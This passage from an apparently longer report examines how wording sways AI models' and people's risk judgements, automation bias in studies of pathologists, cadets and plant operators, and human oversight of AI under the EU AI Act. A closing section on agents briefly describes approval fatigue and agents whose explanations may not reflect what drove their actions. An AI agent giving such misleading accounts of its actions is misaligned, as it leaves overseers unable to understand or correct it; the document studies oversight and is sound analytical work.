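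Gemini 2.5 Pro did very well in the gambles, yet it changed its advice in a third of Zhang and colleagues' comparisons, and so did GPT-5. The most likely reason is that a model can calculate the answer to a gamble but not to a request for advice. The startup question gives the chance of a good outcome but not how much the investor stands to gain, so the model has to make a judgement, which the wording can influence. The outbreak scenario would pose a similar difficulty, since both options save 200 people on average and the calculation doesn't favour either.

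The two tasks also allowed different answers. In the gambles, a model had to pick one of two options, while in the advice task it could also answer "uncertain", and nearly all changes in advice involved that answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro reversed its advice outright in only 0.21% of comparisons, so counting only reversals would have made its advice look almost perfectly stable.

The gamble test itself may be flawed. Ge and colleagues' consistency formula rewards a model for choosing one option with gains and the other with losses. This makes sense if they turned amounts won into amounts lost, because a model that prefers the larger average gain should avoid the larger average loss. But the Polish regulators who took a certain benefit and gambled to avoid a loss would also score as consistent, so a high score is weak evidence that a model would give the same advice when the same outcome is described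 in two ways. The study also used only three basic pairs of gambles, so it covers a narrow set of decisions.

Risk assessment usually resembles the advice task more than the gamble. An assessor deciding whether to restart a pump rarely has a known payoff for every outcome, so it would be unwise to assume that wording doesn't affect a reasoning model's advice.

### Questions that suggest an answer

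Wording can also influence a model when the prompt contains no probability. An inspector who asks "Is the seal causing this leak?" instead of "What is causing this leak?" suggests a cause to the model.

*Framing QA* (Kim, Bean and colleagues, 2026) tested nine open models on questions that name a possible answer, using cases from law, medicine and finance. In multiple-choice tests, the models answered 55–62% of neutral questions correctly. They got 70–90% right when the question named the right answer and 48–62% when it named a wrong one. This could reinforce an inspector's confirmation bias, because a model asked about the inspector's theory of a leak would be most accurate when that theory is already right.

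In the study, no model answered every yes-or-no question about any case correctly. But each case generated more than 50 such questions, and the models averaged 52–61% on them, when guessing would get about half right. Models that weak would fail almost every case under such a strict test, even without any framing effect. Larger models in the same family generally did better on misleading questions, but Kim and colleagues did not test the largest commercial models on any of these questions. They also required very short answers, which left no room for reasoning.

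In *DeFrame*, Lim, Kim and Whang (2026) offer a possible remedy for prompts without numbers, though they studied social stereotypes rather than physical risk. They asked eight small models about each stereotype in both positive and negative terms. The models gave more biased answers to negative wording in a multiple-choice test, but more harmful answers to positive wording when they wrote freely.

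In their method, the model first answers the question as asked. It then rewrites the question in the opposite wording, uses both versions to draft a guideline for a consistent answer, and revises its first answer to match. This reduced the difference between wordings by 92% on average in the multiple-choice test, but required four calls to the model for each question. The gains were smaller in free writing, where the difference for one model fell from 3.1 percentage points to 1.7. An assessor could use the same steps on a hazard question, but someone would have to test them for that use, because questions about stereotypes are very different from questions about valves.

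### Engineering hazards and newer models

None of these experiments asked a model to rate a hazard at a plant. Searches of the preprint literature found no tests of gain and loss wording that used engineering hazards, and none that used models newer than the seven that gave advice in Zhang and colleagues' study. Newer models may be less sensitive to wording, but no published measurement seems to show it. GPT-5 changed its advice more often than the older GPT-4.1-mini, so being newer doesn't seem to be enough.

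*SAFARI* (2026) evaluates several leading models on real hazard analyses from industry. The models describe hazardous events and rate how severe each one is, how often people are exposed to it and how well they can control it. The paper measures the quality of the analysis, not the effect of wording. A researcher could fill that gap with fairly little work by writing each hazardous event in two complementary ways and comparing the ratings.

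Until someone does, we should be careful with results from a single prompt. *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* (2026), a review of language models in safety engineering, reports that many studies test the models' usefulness by prompting them. It concludes that prompting alone can help with early ideas but is not enough for regulated safety analysis. If ratings change with the wording, a study that tries only one prompt can't show how much they vary.

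### When people and models lean in opposite directions

Loss wording raised the models' risk scores in the advice experiment, whereas gain wording raised the risk implied by the assessors' ratings in Uyar and Paksoy's aviation study. The table compares these results with those for gambles and sure options.

| Task | Effect of loss wording, compared with gain wording |
| --- | --- |
| Aviation assessors rate how likely an event is | Lower implied risk |
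| AI models advise on one action | Higher risk score, more cautious advice |
| People or AI models choose between a sure option and a gamble | More gambling |

Loss wording made models more cautious in one task and more willing to gamble in another. These results are compatible because the direction of the effect depends on the task, as it does in people. When a user asks about one action, loss wording associates that action with failure, and the alternative is to do nothing. When both options involve losses, the sure option becomes a sure loss, while the gamble offers a chance of avoiding the loss.

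Averaging an assessor's rating with a model's would not reliably cancel out the errors in the first two rows. Under loss wording, one might rate a risk too low and the other too high, but their average would be about right only if the errors were similar in size. The assessors' shift varied with the event, and the largest shift for a model was about ten times the smallest. The two five-point scales also differed, as one measured the probability of an event and the other measured the risk of an action.

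The assessor and the model may receive different wording. Suppose a company's form asks how likely a technician is to miss an oil leak. The assessor, responding as the Turkish staff did, gives a low rating. Before signing, the assessor asks an AI model for a second opinion and tells it that the technician has an 80% chance of finding any leak. This gain wording tends to make a model's advice less cautious. Both errors make it more likely that the aircraft will be allowed to fly, and the model's answer looks like independent support for the assessor's rating.

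## How people use an AI's risk advice

An assessor who asks an AI system for advice still has to decide what to do with it. They may spot a mistake before it does any harm, or ignore good advice and get no benefit from it.

Suppose an AI system reads a plant's maintenance records and lists the pumps that need attention. An engineer who follows the list and shuts down a pump in good condition makes what researchers call a commission error. If the engineer never checks a worn pump because the AI didn't list it, that is an omission error. Automation bias includes both kinds of error. Complacency is the related habit of checking an automated system less than its track record justifies.

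The AI's estimate can also act as an anchor, pulling people's own estimates towards it. For example, an engineer who would have put a pump's chance of failing this year at 10% might answer 25% after seeing the AI's estimate of 30%. The opposite problem is algorithm aversion, in which people reject an algorithm's advice in favour of their own judgement, sometimes despite evidence that the algorithm is more reliable.

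Rejecting good advice can be as deadly as following bad advice. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, trusted its own wrong judgement instead. A company that simply tells its engineers to distrust the AI may therefore prevent some accidents but cause others.

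### Why rare errors are hard to catch

The psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey argued in 2010 that complacency and automation bias come from how people allocate attention, not from mere carelessness. An operator has limited attention and usually several tasks. Checking a machine that is nearly always right seldom reveals an error, while the other tasks need work now, so the operator's attention shifts to them. The operator may still look at the machine's output, but without comparing it with anything.

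Rare errors are the hardest to catch. Suppose an engineer reviews 20 AI ratings every working day. If one in ten is wrong, the engineer meets two errors a day and has good reason to stay alert. If one in 1,000 is wrong, the engineer meets an error about once every ten weeks and gets almost no practice at spotting one. Kahn and colleagues quote a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors when the automation was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied.

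The more accurate system can still be safer overall. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the engineer catches 80% of the errors when one rating in ten is wrong, but only 20% when one in 1,000 is wrong. Then 2% of all ratings are uncaught errors with the first system and 0.08% with the second. The danger is that a company might plan as if the engineer would still catch 80% of the rare errors. It would then expect 0.02% of ratings to be uncaught errors, a quarter of the actual rate.

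### What a human check is worth

Suppose an AI system misses 10% of the hazards at a plant, and the person who checks its work also misses 10%. It is tempting to multiply the two figures and conclude that only 1% of hazards get past both. That is correct only if the person is no more likely to miss a hazard when the AI has missed it too. The general rule is:

P(both miss) = P(AI misses) × P(person misses, given that the AI missed)

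If the person misses half of the hazards the AI misses, both will miss 0.10 × 0.50, or 5%, of all hazards. At a plant with 200 hazards, ten would get past both checks instead of two.

Testing the AI and the person separately would not reveal the problem. The AI misses 20 of the 200 hazards. The person could miss ten of those 20 and ten of the 180 that the AI found, which is still 10% overall. To find out how much the person's check helps, the company has to count how many of the AI's 20 missed hazards the person catches.

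A person and an AI can miss the same hazards even if the person never sees the AI's work. Some hazards are hard for anyone to find, and the person and the AI may rely on the same drawings and incident reports. The overlap grows if the AI's output changes where the person looks. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, describe how this happens with images and long texts, which are so tiring to search that people may look only at the parts the AI has highlighted.

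### Pathologists and tumour cells

One way to measure reliance on AI is to plant errors in its advice. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) did this with 2,784 people recruited online. The participants first answered a survey about their attitudes to AI. A week later they received an invitation to a seemingly unrelated job, extracting greenhouse gas figures from ten tables in company reports. They saw suggested answers, supposedly from an AI, that the researchers had prepared by hand to include four types of error that real language models make. The researchers could check each participant's answers against correct figures that experts had already established.

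In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) studied 28 people who work in pathology, most with over 15 years of experience, using a working AI that made its own mistakes rather than errors planted by researchers. The participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells among all cells in each of 20 tissue images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with the AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, half of the images had a time limit of ten seconds each.

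With the AI's advice, people's average error fell from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7 when they had no time limit, and from 15.3 to 12.2 when they had one. Everyone worked alone first, so practice may account for some of the improvement.

Accuracy matters most near 25% tumour cells, the minimum a common genetic test needs to work reliably. Rosbach and colleagues found that people moved their estimate across this threshold to agree with the AI in 67 of 560 ratings. The AI made estimates more accurate on average, but 29 of these changes corrected a mistake and 38 replaced a correct judgement with a wrong one. Those 38 give an automation bias rate of 7%, in line with the 6% to 11% reported in earlier medical research.

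The AI may not have caused all 38 reversals. People who estimate the same image twice often give different answers, and no group repeated the task without AI to show how often this happens. But the 7% is a share of all ratings, including those where the AI was right, so the risk must be higher when the AI is wrong.

To measure anchoring, the researchers modelled each final estimate as a mixture of the person's own earlier estimate and the AI's:

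final estimate = (1 − w) × own estimate + w × AI's estimate

For the engineer who moved from 10% to 25% after seeing the AI's 30%, the weight w is 0.75. The pathology staff gave the AI's estimate a weight of 0.44 and their own a weight of 0.55. (The researchers fitted the two weights separately, so they do not add up to exactly 1.)

A weight of 0.44 is not obviously too high. If an adviser is independent and about as good as you are, it is sensible to average your two estimates, and in studies of advice people usually move only about 30% of the way towards the adviser's estimate. More worryingly, the participants also moved towards the AI's estimate when it was poor, though by less, which suggests that they recognised some bad advice but could not ignore it.

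The time limit made people rely on the AI more, raising the weight they gave its advice from 0.41 to 0.48. Harmful reversals were no more frequent under the limit, but their average error rose from 19.4 to 27.8 percentage points. More experienced participants relied on the AI less. People were also more confident when they had the AI's help, and those who were most confident with it relied on it most. An assessor's confidence is therefore poor evidence that they have checked the advice properly.

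### Cadets and civilians

Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries. Both groups had attended university and averaged about 22 years old. Each person learned to tell friendly from enemy aircraft by the shape of the wings and tail. In each of ten timed trials, they gave an answer, usually received a recommendation from a supposed AI or human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers decided at random whether each recommendation was right.

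The table covers the easier trials with AI advice, in which people could check the answer for themselves.

| | Public | Cadets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct answers in practice, before any advice | 52% | 77% |
| Trials with AI advice | 1,592 | 516 |
| AI was wrong and the person switched to its answer | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| AI was right and the person did not switch | 45.1% | 44.4% |

As a share of all trials, the measure also used for the pathologists, cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public did. Counting only trials with wrong advice and adjusting for differences between the groups, the researchers estimated that the public followed it 18.2% of the time and cadets 8.3%.

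Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and experience with AI made the cadets more careful. The experiment did not vary anyone's training, so it can't confirm this. The cadets were also much better at the task. The public scored 52% in practice, about what guessing would produce with two possible answers, and a person who is guessing loses little by taking advice. The gap remained after a statistical adjustment that included practice scores, but five practice trials are a rough measure of skill. The cadets also took part later, in 2025 rather than 2022, after AI had become much more familiar.

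The study counts every trial in the last row as algorithm aversion and concludes that aversion was far more common than automation bias. This conclusion looks doubtful because in many of these trials the AI probably agreed with a cadet's correct first answer, so the cadet had no reason to switch. The row contains about as many trials as the total in which the AI gave any advice, including advice that matched the first answer. If all of them were rejections, cadets would have refused correct advice about nine times in ten, even though they could identify most of the aircraft unaided.

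### In a simulated control room

Unlike pathologists and cadets, plant operators make decisions while the plant keeps changing. *Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) tested AI support in a simulated formaldehyde plant. The 92 participants, mostly master's students in chemical engineering, were split into four groups of 23. The first group had ordinary alarms. The second had a system that filtered out the less important alarms. The third had the filter and on-screen procedures instead of paper ones. The fourth had the filter, the on-screen procedures and an AI that detected the fault early, explained the likely consequences and gave a short list of recovery steps.

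Comparing the last two groups shows the effect of the AI. In two scenarios without many alarms, a failed pressure controller and the loss of the main nitrogen supply, participants with the AI reacted faster and restored the pressure sooner. In the nitrogen scenario, they also adjusted the equipment more accurately and had less serious outcomes.

In the third, harder scenario, the reactor was at risk of overheating and the operator faced a flood of alarms. Participants with the AI acknowledged more alarms than those without it, but the groups did not differ significantly on any other measure. The alarm filter may have been more useful here, since participants who had it were less likely to let the reactor reach its highest temperature alarm than those with ordinary alarms (p = 0.034). However, the researchers made dozens of such comparisons, so this result could be due to chance.

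In the pressure scenario, people with the AI also opened fewer written procedures. That saves time when the AI is right, but an operator would need the procedure to discover that one of the AI's steps was wrong. These comparisons measure the value of good support, so we can't infer how the same operators would cope with bad advice.

### Are professionals less susceptible?

Professionals working on their own tasks seem to show less automation bias than other people. Ziadeh and Knoche collected 37 evaluations of AI systems that help people analyse data and make decisions. By their count, nine found automation bias and four did not. They then looked at who had taken part:

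- Five of the studies that found bias recruited workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, for tasks such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend.
- Two tested people with relevant expertise on a task outside their normal work, such as medical students labelling articles by topic.
- Three tested experts on tasks like those in their own jobs and found much weaker bias.
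- The four studies that found no bias also tested experts on realistic tasks.

The first three groups add up to ten studies rather than nine, and the survey lists one study twice, but correcting the count would not change the pattern. Ziadeh and Knoche think motivation explains much of the pattern. Online workers earn more by finishing quickly and lose nothing if they misjudge a stranger's risk of reoffending.

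The pattern is suggestive, but it rests on seven studies with experts doing realistic tasks. The studies also differed in other ways. In many of those that found bias, people had to predict the future, which is harder than judging something they can see. A small study can easily miss a modest effect, so finding no bias does not show there was none. The pathology experiment found both anchoring and a 7% rate of harmful reversals among professionals doing a routine task. These results fit a weaker bias better than no bias.

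Experts in an experiment also know that they are being studied, and often suspect that the AI will make mistakes. An engineer who has used a reliable tool every day for three years has less reason for suspicion, and Parasuraman and Manzey's account predicts that this engineer will check the tool less. Short experiments on professionals may therefore understate the bias they develop on the job, although experiments on online workers may exaggerate it.

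### When an AI drafts the hazard list

In all these experiments, the person knew which question to answer, but in hazard analysis, part of the job is to think of the questions. Engineers have begun to try language models on two common methods. In HAZOP, which chemical companies use, a team studies a system section by section. In STPA (system-theoretic process analysis), analysts map what controls what, then ask which commands would be dangerous if given, withheld or mistimed.

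*The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) summarises several trials of language models in hazard analysis. In a HAZOP trial of four leading models, only 19% to 37% of the scenarios the models produced were valid. In an STPA trial, an expert had to correct about half of the unsafe commands that ChatGPT-4 proposed. In another trial, 64% of a model's answers about hazards contained something useful. These trials date from 2023 to 2025, so current models may do better.

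The trials measured the quality of what the models wrote. An engineer can read a nonsensical scenario and delete it, but the output gives no sign of a hazard that the model omitted. Siddique gives the example of a robot that helps elderly people at home. An AI might correctly list mechanical failures and collisions but omit what could happen when a user with dementia does not understand a warning. An engineer who starts from this list may improve the entries on collisions without ever considering dementia.

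Siddique uses the term "competence shadow" for this narrowing and gives four reasons for it. The AI's categories make other kinds of hazard harder to think of. Reviewers spend most of their time verifying what the AI found, because that work has a clear end, unlike searching for omissions. A reviewer who thinks of something the AI left out may doubt it and drop it. Managers who see a draft produced in minutes may allow less time for the whole analysis.

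He then turns these reasons into a calculation. An engineer working alone finds 85% of the hazards and the AI finds 65%. When the engineer reviews the AI's list, each reason leaves only a fraction of the engineer's ability to find anything new: 0.8 for the AI's categories, 0.3 for the time left for searching, 0.7 for self-doubt and 0.6 for the shorter schedule. Multiplied together, they leave about 0.10. The share of hazards found is:

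0.65 + 0.35 × 0.10 × 0.85 = 0.68

The engineer and the AI together find 68% of the hazards, while the engineer alone would have found 85%. The AI misses 35% of the hazards and the engineer misses about 91% of those, so both miss 32% of the total.

According to Siddique's formula, the AI would have to find about 84% of the hazards unaided before this arrangement matched the engineer working alone. (The paper gives the threshold as 74%, which does not follow from its formula and inputs.) He compares the arrangement with three others:

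| Way of working | People in the calculation | Hazards found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Person works without AI | 1 | 85% |
| AI drafts the list and a person reviews it | 1 | 68% |
| AI only formats, cross-references and documents | 1 | 84% |
| People and AI work separately, then combine their lists | 3 | 88% |
| Person drafts the list and AI suggests additions | 1 | 90% |

These percentages come from inputs that Siddique chose as plausible illustrations, and he says nobody has yet measured those inputs in safety engineering. He argues that his conclusions hold for a wide range of values, but some depend on the values he chose. For example, with the same AI and the same engineer, reviewing the AI's draft would beat working alone if the reviewer kept at least 67% of their ability to find what the AI missed, and Siddique assumes they keep 10%. The real figure could be above or below 67%, and it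 probably varies between teams.

The 10% figure may be too low because the calculation assumes that engineers with 30% of the time would find 30% as many omissions. Engineers probably find the more obvious omissions early, in which case they would still find more than 30% as many.

The comparison is also uneven because working separately uses three people, while reviewing the AI's draft uses one. With one person, the formula for separate work gives 84%, slightly worse than that person without AI. The top result, 90%, also leaves out the shorter schedule, although Siddique says time pressure affects that arrangement too. If managers cut the person's time by the same 40%, the result falls to about 67%, and the advantage over reviewing an AI's draft disappears. The table is therefore a poor basis for choosing between the arrangements, but it shows what a trial would need to measure.

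Some evidence from other kinds of work supports the central worry. Siddique cites a field experiment with 758 consultants, in which AI assistance lowered performance by 19 percentage points on work beyond the AI's abilities. A comparable experiment on hazard analysis would have two groups of engineers analyze the same plant, one with an AI's draft and one without, and count how many of the hazards missing from the draft each group found. This would directly measure how often engineers miss the same hazards as the AI.

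### "95% accurate" or "wrong 1 time in 20"

How much people rely on an AI may also depend on how someone describes its record. "95% accurate" and "wrong 1 time in 20" mean the same thing, so by the standard of description invariance, people should rely on the AI equally whichever description they are given.

Kahn and colleagues also told participants either that the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or that it was still in testing. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of trials when they believed the adviser was well tested and in 4.6% when they did not. For the public, the rates were almost the same, at 11.7% and 11.4%. A single sentence about an AI can therefore nearly double how often some people act on its advice. This was not a framing effect, because extensive testing is a real reason to trust an adviser more. In the experiment, however, the sentence was unrelated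 to the quality of the advice, since the researchers had set its accuracy at random.

To test framing, a researcher could tell half of the assessors that the AI is "95% accurate" and the other half that it is "wrong 1 time in 20", then have everyone review the same advice with the same planted errors. The second wording might not make people more careful, since the direction of the effect changed with the task in earlier experiments on wording. The researcher would also have to count how often each group rejected good advice, because a wording that makes people suspicious of everything could lead them to accept less bad advice but reject more good advice.

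An assessor can't tell from an overall accuracy figure what kind of mistake to look for. Suppose two of a plant's 100 valves are faulty. An AI that declares every valve sound is 98% accurate but misses both faults. An AI that finds both but also raises five false alarms is only 95% accurate, yet it is much more useful to someone trying to prevent a leak. An assessor would learn more from knowing how many of the faulty valves the AI finds and how many of its warnings are false.

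## Human oversight of AI in critical infrastructure

The overseer of an AI system is responsible for the system itself and has more to decide than an engineer who checks whether its list of worn pumps is right. If a water company installs an AI system that monitors its pumps for faults and can switch a pump off, the overseer has to accept the system for service, set the thresholds at which it raises an alarm or shuts down a pump, approve the actions it may not take alone, classify incidents, and decide when to stop the system.

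### Five judgements and their likely biases

| Judgement | Bias most likely to matter | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accepting the system for service | Framing effect | Inference from aviation staff who rated hazards |
| Setting alarm and shutdown thresholds | Anchoring on the supplier's default | Inference from pathology staff who saw an AI's estimate |
| Approving single actions | Automation bias | Direct for professionals taking AI advice, but in pathology; inference for infrastructure |
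| Classifying incidents | Outcome bias | Inference from research on accidents; the direct evidence, from nuclear officials, is of noise |
| Deciding to stop the system | Gambling to avoid a sure loss | Inference from choices on paper by safety workers and regulators |

None of this evidence comes from people overseeing AI at a working plant, so the table lists hypotheses to test rather than known failures.

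A supplier might set the alarm to sound whenever the system puts the chance of a fault above 70%. An overseer may then keep the threshold close to 70%, just as the pathology staff moved towards an AI's estimate even when it was poor. The right threshold depends on how much worse a missed fault is than a false alarm at the particular plant, which the supplier probably doesn't know.

Stopping an AI system guarantees some disruption, such as a night of manual work, while leaving it on may cause none. People often gamble when the alternative is a sure loss, so overseers might wait too long to stop it. But the players in the subway-flooding game seemed to become overcautious after trains were trapped. An overseer could therefore be too slow to stop a system until it has its first accident, then too quick to stop it afterwards.

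Outcome bias could enter incident reports through the law. According to the text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the AI Act defines a serious incident by its result: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment. Near misses don't qualify. The 1977 event at Davis-Besse, which foreshadowed Three Mile Island but did no serious harm, would probably have fallen outside the definition even if an AI system had caused it. A company that wants to learn from such events has to record them voluntarily.

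### 98% detection or two missed faults?

In an invented case, a water company has used a fault-detection system for a year, and an overseer must decide whether to keep it. Engineers simulated 100 faults, and the system detected 98. One draft of the approval form reads "continue operation with 98% detection", and the other reads "accept 2 missed faults in 100".

Both drafts report the same test, so description invariance requires the same decision. But the first gives the percentage of faults found, while the second gives the number missed. "Continue" also suggests that nothing is changing, whereas "accept" makes the overseer the person who agreed to the misses. If two groups of overseers decided differently, we couldn't tell which of these three differences was the cause.

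It is also hard to predict which draft would make overseers more cautious. Wording that framed outcomes as losses made AI models more cautious when they advised on a single action, but it made aviation staff rate bad outcomes as less likely.

The larger problem is that neither draft contains enough information to make a decision. Suppose the pumps develop 50 faults a year, staff inspections alone would catch 90% of them, and one in 20 missed faults interrupts the water supply.

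| Method | Faults missed per year | Interruptions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inspections alone | 5 | One every 4 years |
| AI system alone | 1 | One every 20 years |

On these figures, the company should prefer the AI system, whichever form of them the overseer receives. The test was fairly small, with 100 faults, so the 95% confidence interval for the share missed runs from about 0.2% to 7%. Even at 7%, the system would miss 3.5 faults a year, fewer than the five that inspections miss. But if inspections caught 99% of faults, they would miss only one every two years, and replacing them with the AI system would probably be a mistake, even though "98% detection" sounds good. The overseer would also need to know how often the system shuts down a healthy pump.

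### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act makes human oversight a legal requirement for high-risk AI systems. The Act distinguishes the provider, who develops a system, from the deployer, who uses it. In the example, these are the software supplier and the water company. Under the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

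- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware that people tend to rely too much on such a system's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- interrupt it, with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state

The second item, Article 14(4)(b), uses the term "automation bias" and applies particularly to systems that give people information or recommendations for their decisions. The last item, stopping the system in a safe state, can be difficult in infrastructure. A stop button that cut power to every pump could leave a hospital without water, so a safe state might mean holding the current settings while an operator takes over.

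Article 14 requires a second person's confirmation only when a system identifies people remotely from biometric data such as their faces, so one person can approve an AI system's action on a water network or power grid.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) explain in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that deployers, too, have a duty under Article 26 to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They argue that this should include making overseers aware of automation bias, although Article 26 doesn't mention it.

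### Which systems, and from when

In infrastructure such as water or electricity supply, the high-risk category covers only safety components. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, changed the definition of a safety component because lawmakers thought the old one might cover too many systems. Under its recitals, an AI system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property. A system intended only to optimise performance, improve efficiency or assist users has no safety function. The law firm Cuatrecasas reports that the European Commission's draft guidelines similarly treat infrastructure AI as a safety component only if it directly protects physical integrity. They exclude systems that only inform or optimise, or that serve only cybersecurity.

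The classification therefore depends heavily on how the provider describes the system's purpose in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. Pump software sold to prevent dangerous pressure surges would probably be classified as high-risk, while similar software sold to cut electricity bills might not be, even if engineers come to rely on it for safety.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would prevent providers from taking a system out of the high-risk category simply by requiring a human to approve its output. The guidelines would also treat several linked AI systems as one if together they serve a high-risk purpose.

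A provider can still claim an exemption for a system that does only a narrow or preparatory task, or that improves work a person has already finished. Laux and Ruschemeier object that automation bias weakens this distinction, because an engineer may follow a system that is only supposed to support a decision. The provider also makes the initial assessment itself.

The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk rules. The National Law Review reports that the rules for stand-alone systems, including those in critical infrastructure, now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI built into products already covered by certain EU product-safety laws, Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the date as 2 August 2028. The water company's supplier therefore has no duty under Article 14 until December 2027.

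The Omnibus also softened a duty on training. Companies previously had to ensure that staff who work with AI understood it well enough. They now have to take measures to help staff develop this understanding.

### Sector rules and technical standards

The AI Act leaves some products, such as trains and drones, mostly to the laws of their own sectors. Under the Omnibus, those laws should in due course include requirements that correspond to Articles 8 to 15. Their versions of Article 14 may therefore be introduced at different times.

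International standards deal more closely with the engineering. Sharma and Pursiainen describe two documents that the standards bodies ISO and IEC published in 2024. ISO/IEC TR 5469 covers AI in safety-related functions, including the use of conventional safety devices around AI-controlled equipment. For example, a water company might fit a mechanical valve that opens at a fixed pressure whatever the AI does. ISO/IEC TS 8200 covers whether people can observe a system and take control of it, and how the system reacts to uncertainty.

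With such devices, less depends on an overseer's judgement in the moment. The wording of a risk does not affect how a relief valve works, though it might influence the person who chooses the valve's pressure setting. The valve can also stick, as one did at Three Mile Island.

Article 14 does not address framing. Its closest requirement is that overseers be able to interpret the system's output correctly. A supplier might try to meet that requirement by explaining exactly how it calculated "98% detection" without stating the number of missed faults. As Sharma and Pursiainen describe them, the two standards are about control rather than how choices are worded.

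### The dispute over naming one bias

Laux and Ruschemeier believe that Article 14 of the EU AI Act is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. Automation bias is the only psychological bias in the Act, and they find this choice hard to explain because overseers are likely to have other biases, such as algorithm aversion. Researchers don't know whether algorithm aversion cancels out automation bias or adds a second problem.

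Laux and Ruschemeier also criticise the provision on automation bias for requiring awareness rather than better decisions. A provider might read it as a duty to print a warning in the manual. They reject that reading because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, so they think a provider should have to show that its measures work. But a provider controls only some causes of automation bias, such as the design of the screen and the instructions, while the deployer controls the overseer's workload, training and working conditions.

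Enforcement would be difficult even under their stricter reading. A court can't infer automation bias from one wrongly approved shutdown, because the overseer may have had bad information. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine records such as approval times. Forty approvals in two minutes, for example, would suggest that nobody read them. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) also concludes that traditional compliance tests can't easily check whether oversight is effective.

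A warning about automation bias could also make overseers reject too many recommendations. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the water company's system makes 1,000 recommendations a year and 20 are wrong.

| Overseer's behaviour | Wrong advice followed | Good advice rejected | Total mistakes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the warning | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| After the warning | 5 | 30 | 35 |

The warning prevents ten cases of following wrong advice and causes 30 of rejecting good advice. It is worthwhile only if following wrong advice does, on average, more than three times as much harm as rejecting good advice. That may be true if the advice is to keep a damaged pump running. It is less likely if the advice is to shut the pump down, because rejecting good advice then leaves the damaged pump running. Laux and Ruschemeier worry that the law might encourage providers to design for overcorrection,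 while deployers and the public bear the consequences.

There is still a reasonable case for the provision. Researchers haven't settled what causes automation bias in high-risk uses of AI or how to prevent it, so lawmakers had little basis for prescribing a particular remedy. A performance target would also require a known right answer, which many oversight decisions don't have. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that lawmakers may have deliberately tolerated some human error to keep decisions in human hands.

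One option is to build on Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which requires human oversight of high-risk systems, rather than delete it. Technical standards under the Act could refer to the latest research, so that the required measures change as the evidence does. Testing each oversight arrangement for automation bias might be the best method, but lawmakers seem unlikely to impose the cost on every high-risk system. Cost is a weaker objection for infrastructure such as nuclear plants, where operators already train in simulators. A trainer could add wrong AI advice to an exercise and count how often the crew caught it.

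### Can people oversee agents?

Article 14 assumes that a person has time to consider what the AI proposes. An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, choosing its own actions and using other software, and may repeatedly ask for permission. By 2026, researchers disagreed about how much a human overseer could contribute.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, are the most sceptical. They argue that current ways of building and using agents damage the abilities that oversight depends on. An overseer who sees one request after another may develop approval fatigue and stop reading them. The record of what the agent did can be too long and technical to follow in real time, and the agent's explanation may not describe what drove its actions. An overseer who sees the agent's decision before forming an opinion may also anchor on it.

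Mitchell and colleagues' more serious argument is that AI agents erode operators' skill. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this effect in 1983 as an "irony of automation", in which an operator gets less practice as the machine does more, and so is least prepared when it fails. Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a feedback loop in which careless approvals become training data for later agents.

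Some of the evidence about AI agents comes from software development. In one study, experienced programmers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Power-plant crews practise emergencies in ways that most programmers don't, so the crews' skills may fade more slowly. But grid operators may be unable to undo a mistake, as programmers often can.

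Mitchell and colleagues would keep human oversight, but they want developers to interrupt users at important moments and help them regain their grasp of what the agent is doing. They also suggest that employers rotate overseers, train them to recognise fatigue and make sure they keep practising the underlying work.

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. Critics say Article 14 lacks this kind of performance standard. An overseer can reduce harm by taking over when the AI fails, by detecting its errors, or, most ambitiously, by judging when to trust it well enough that the person and the AI together outperform either alone.

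Gaube and colleagues would also divide oversight among several people. At the water company, an operator might stop a wrong shutdown as it happens. An engineer could study months of records and discover that the system misses more faults in winter, which nobody would notice by approving one action at a time. A compliance officer could then require the supplier to retrain the system. Gaube and colleagues accept that effective oversight may be impossible in some settings, and that a badly designed role makes a person responsible for harm they cannot prevent.

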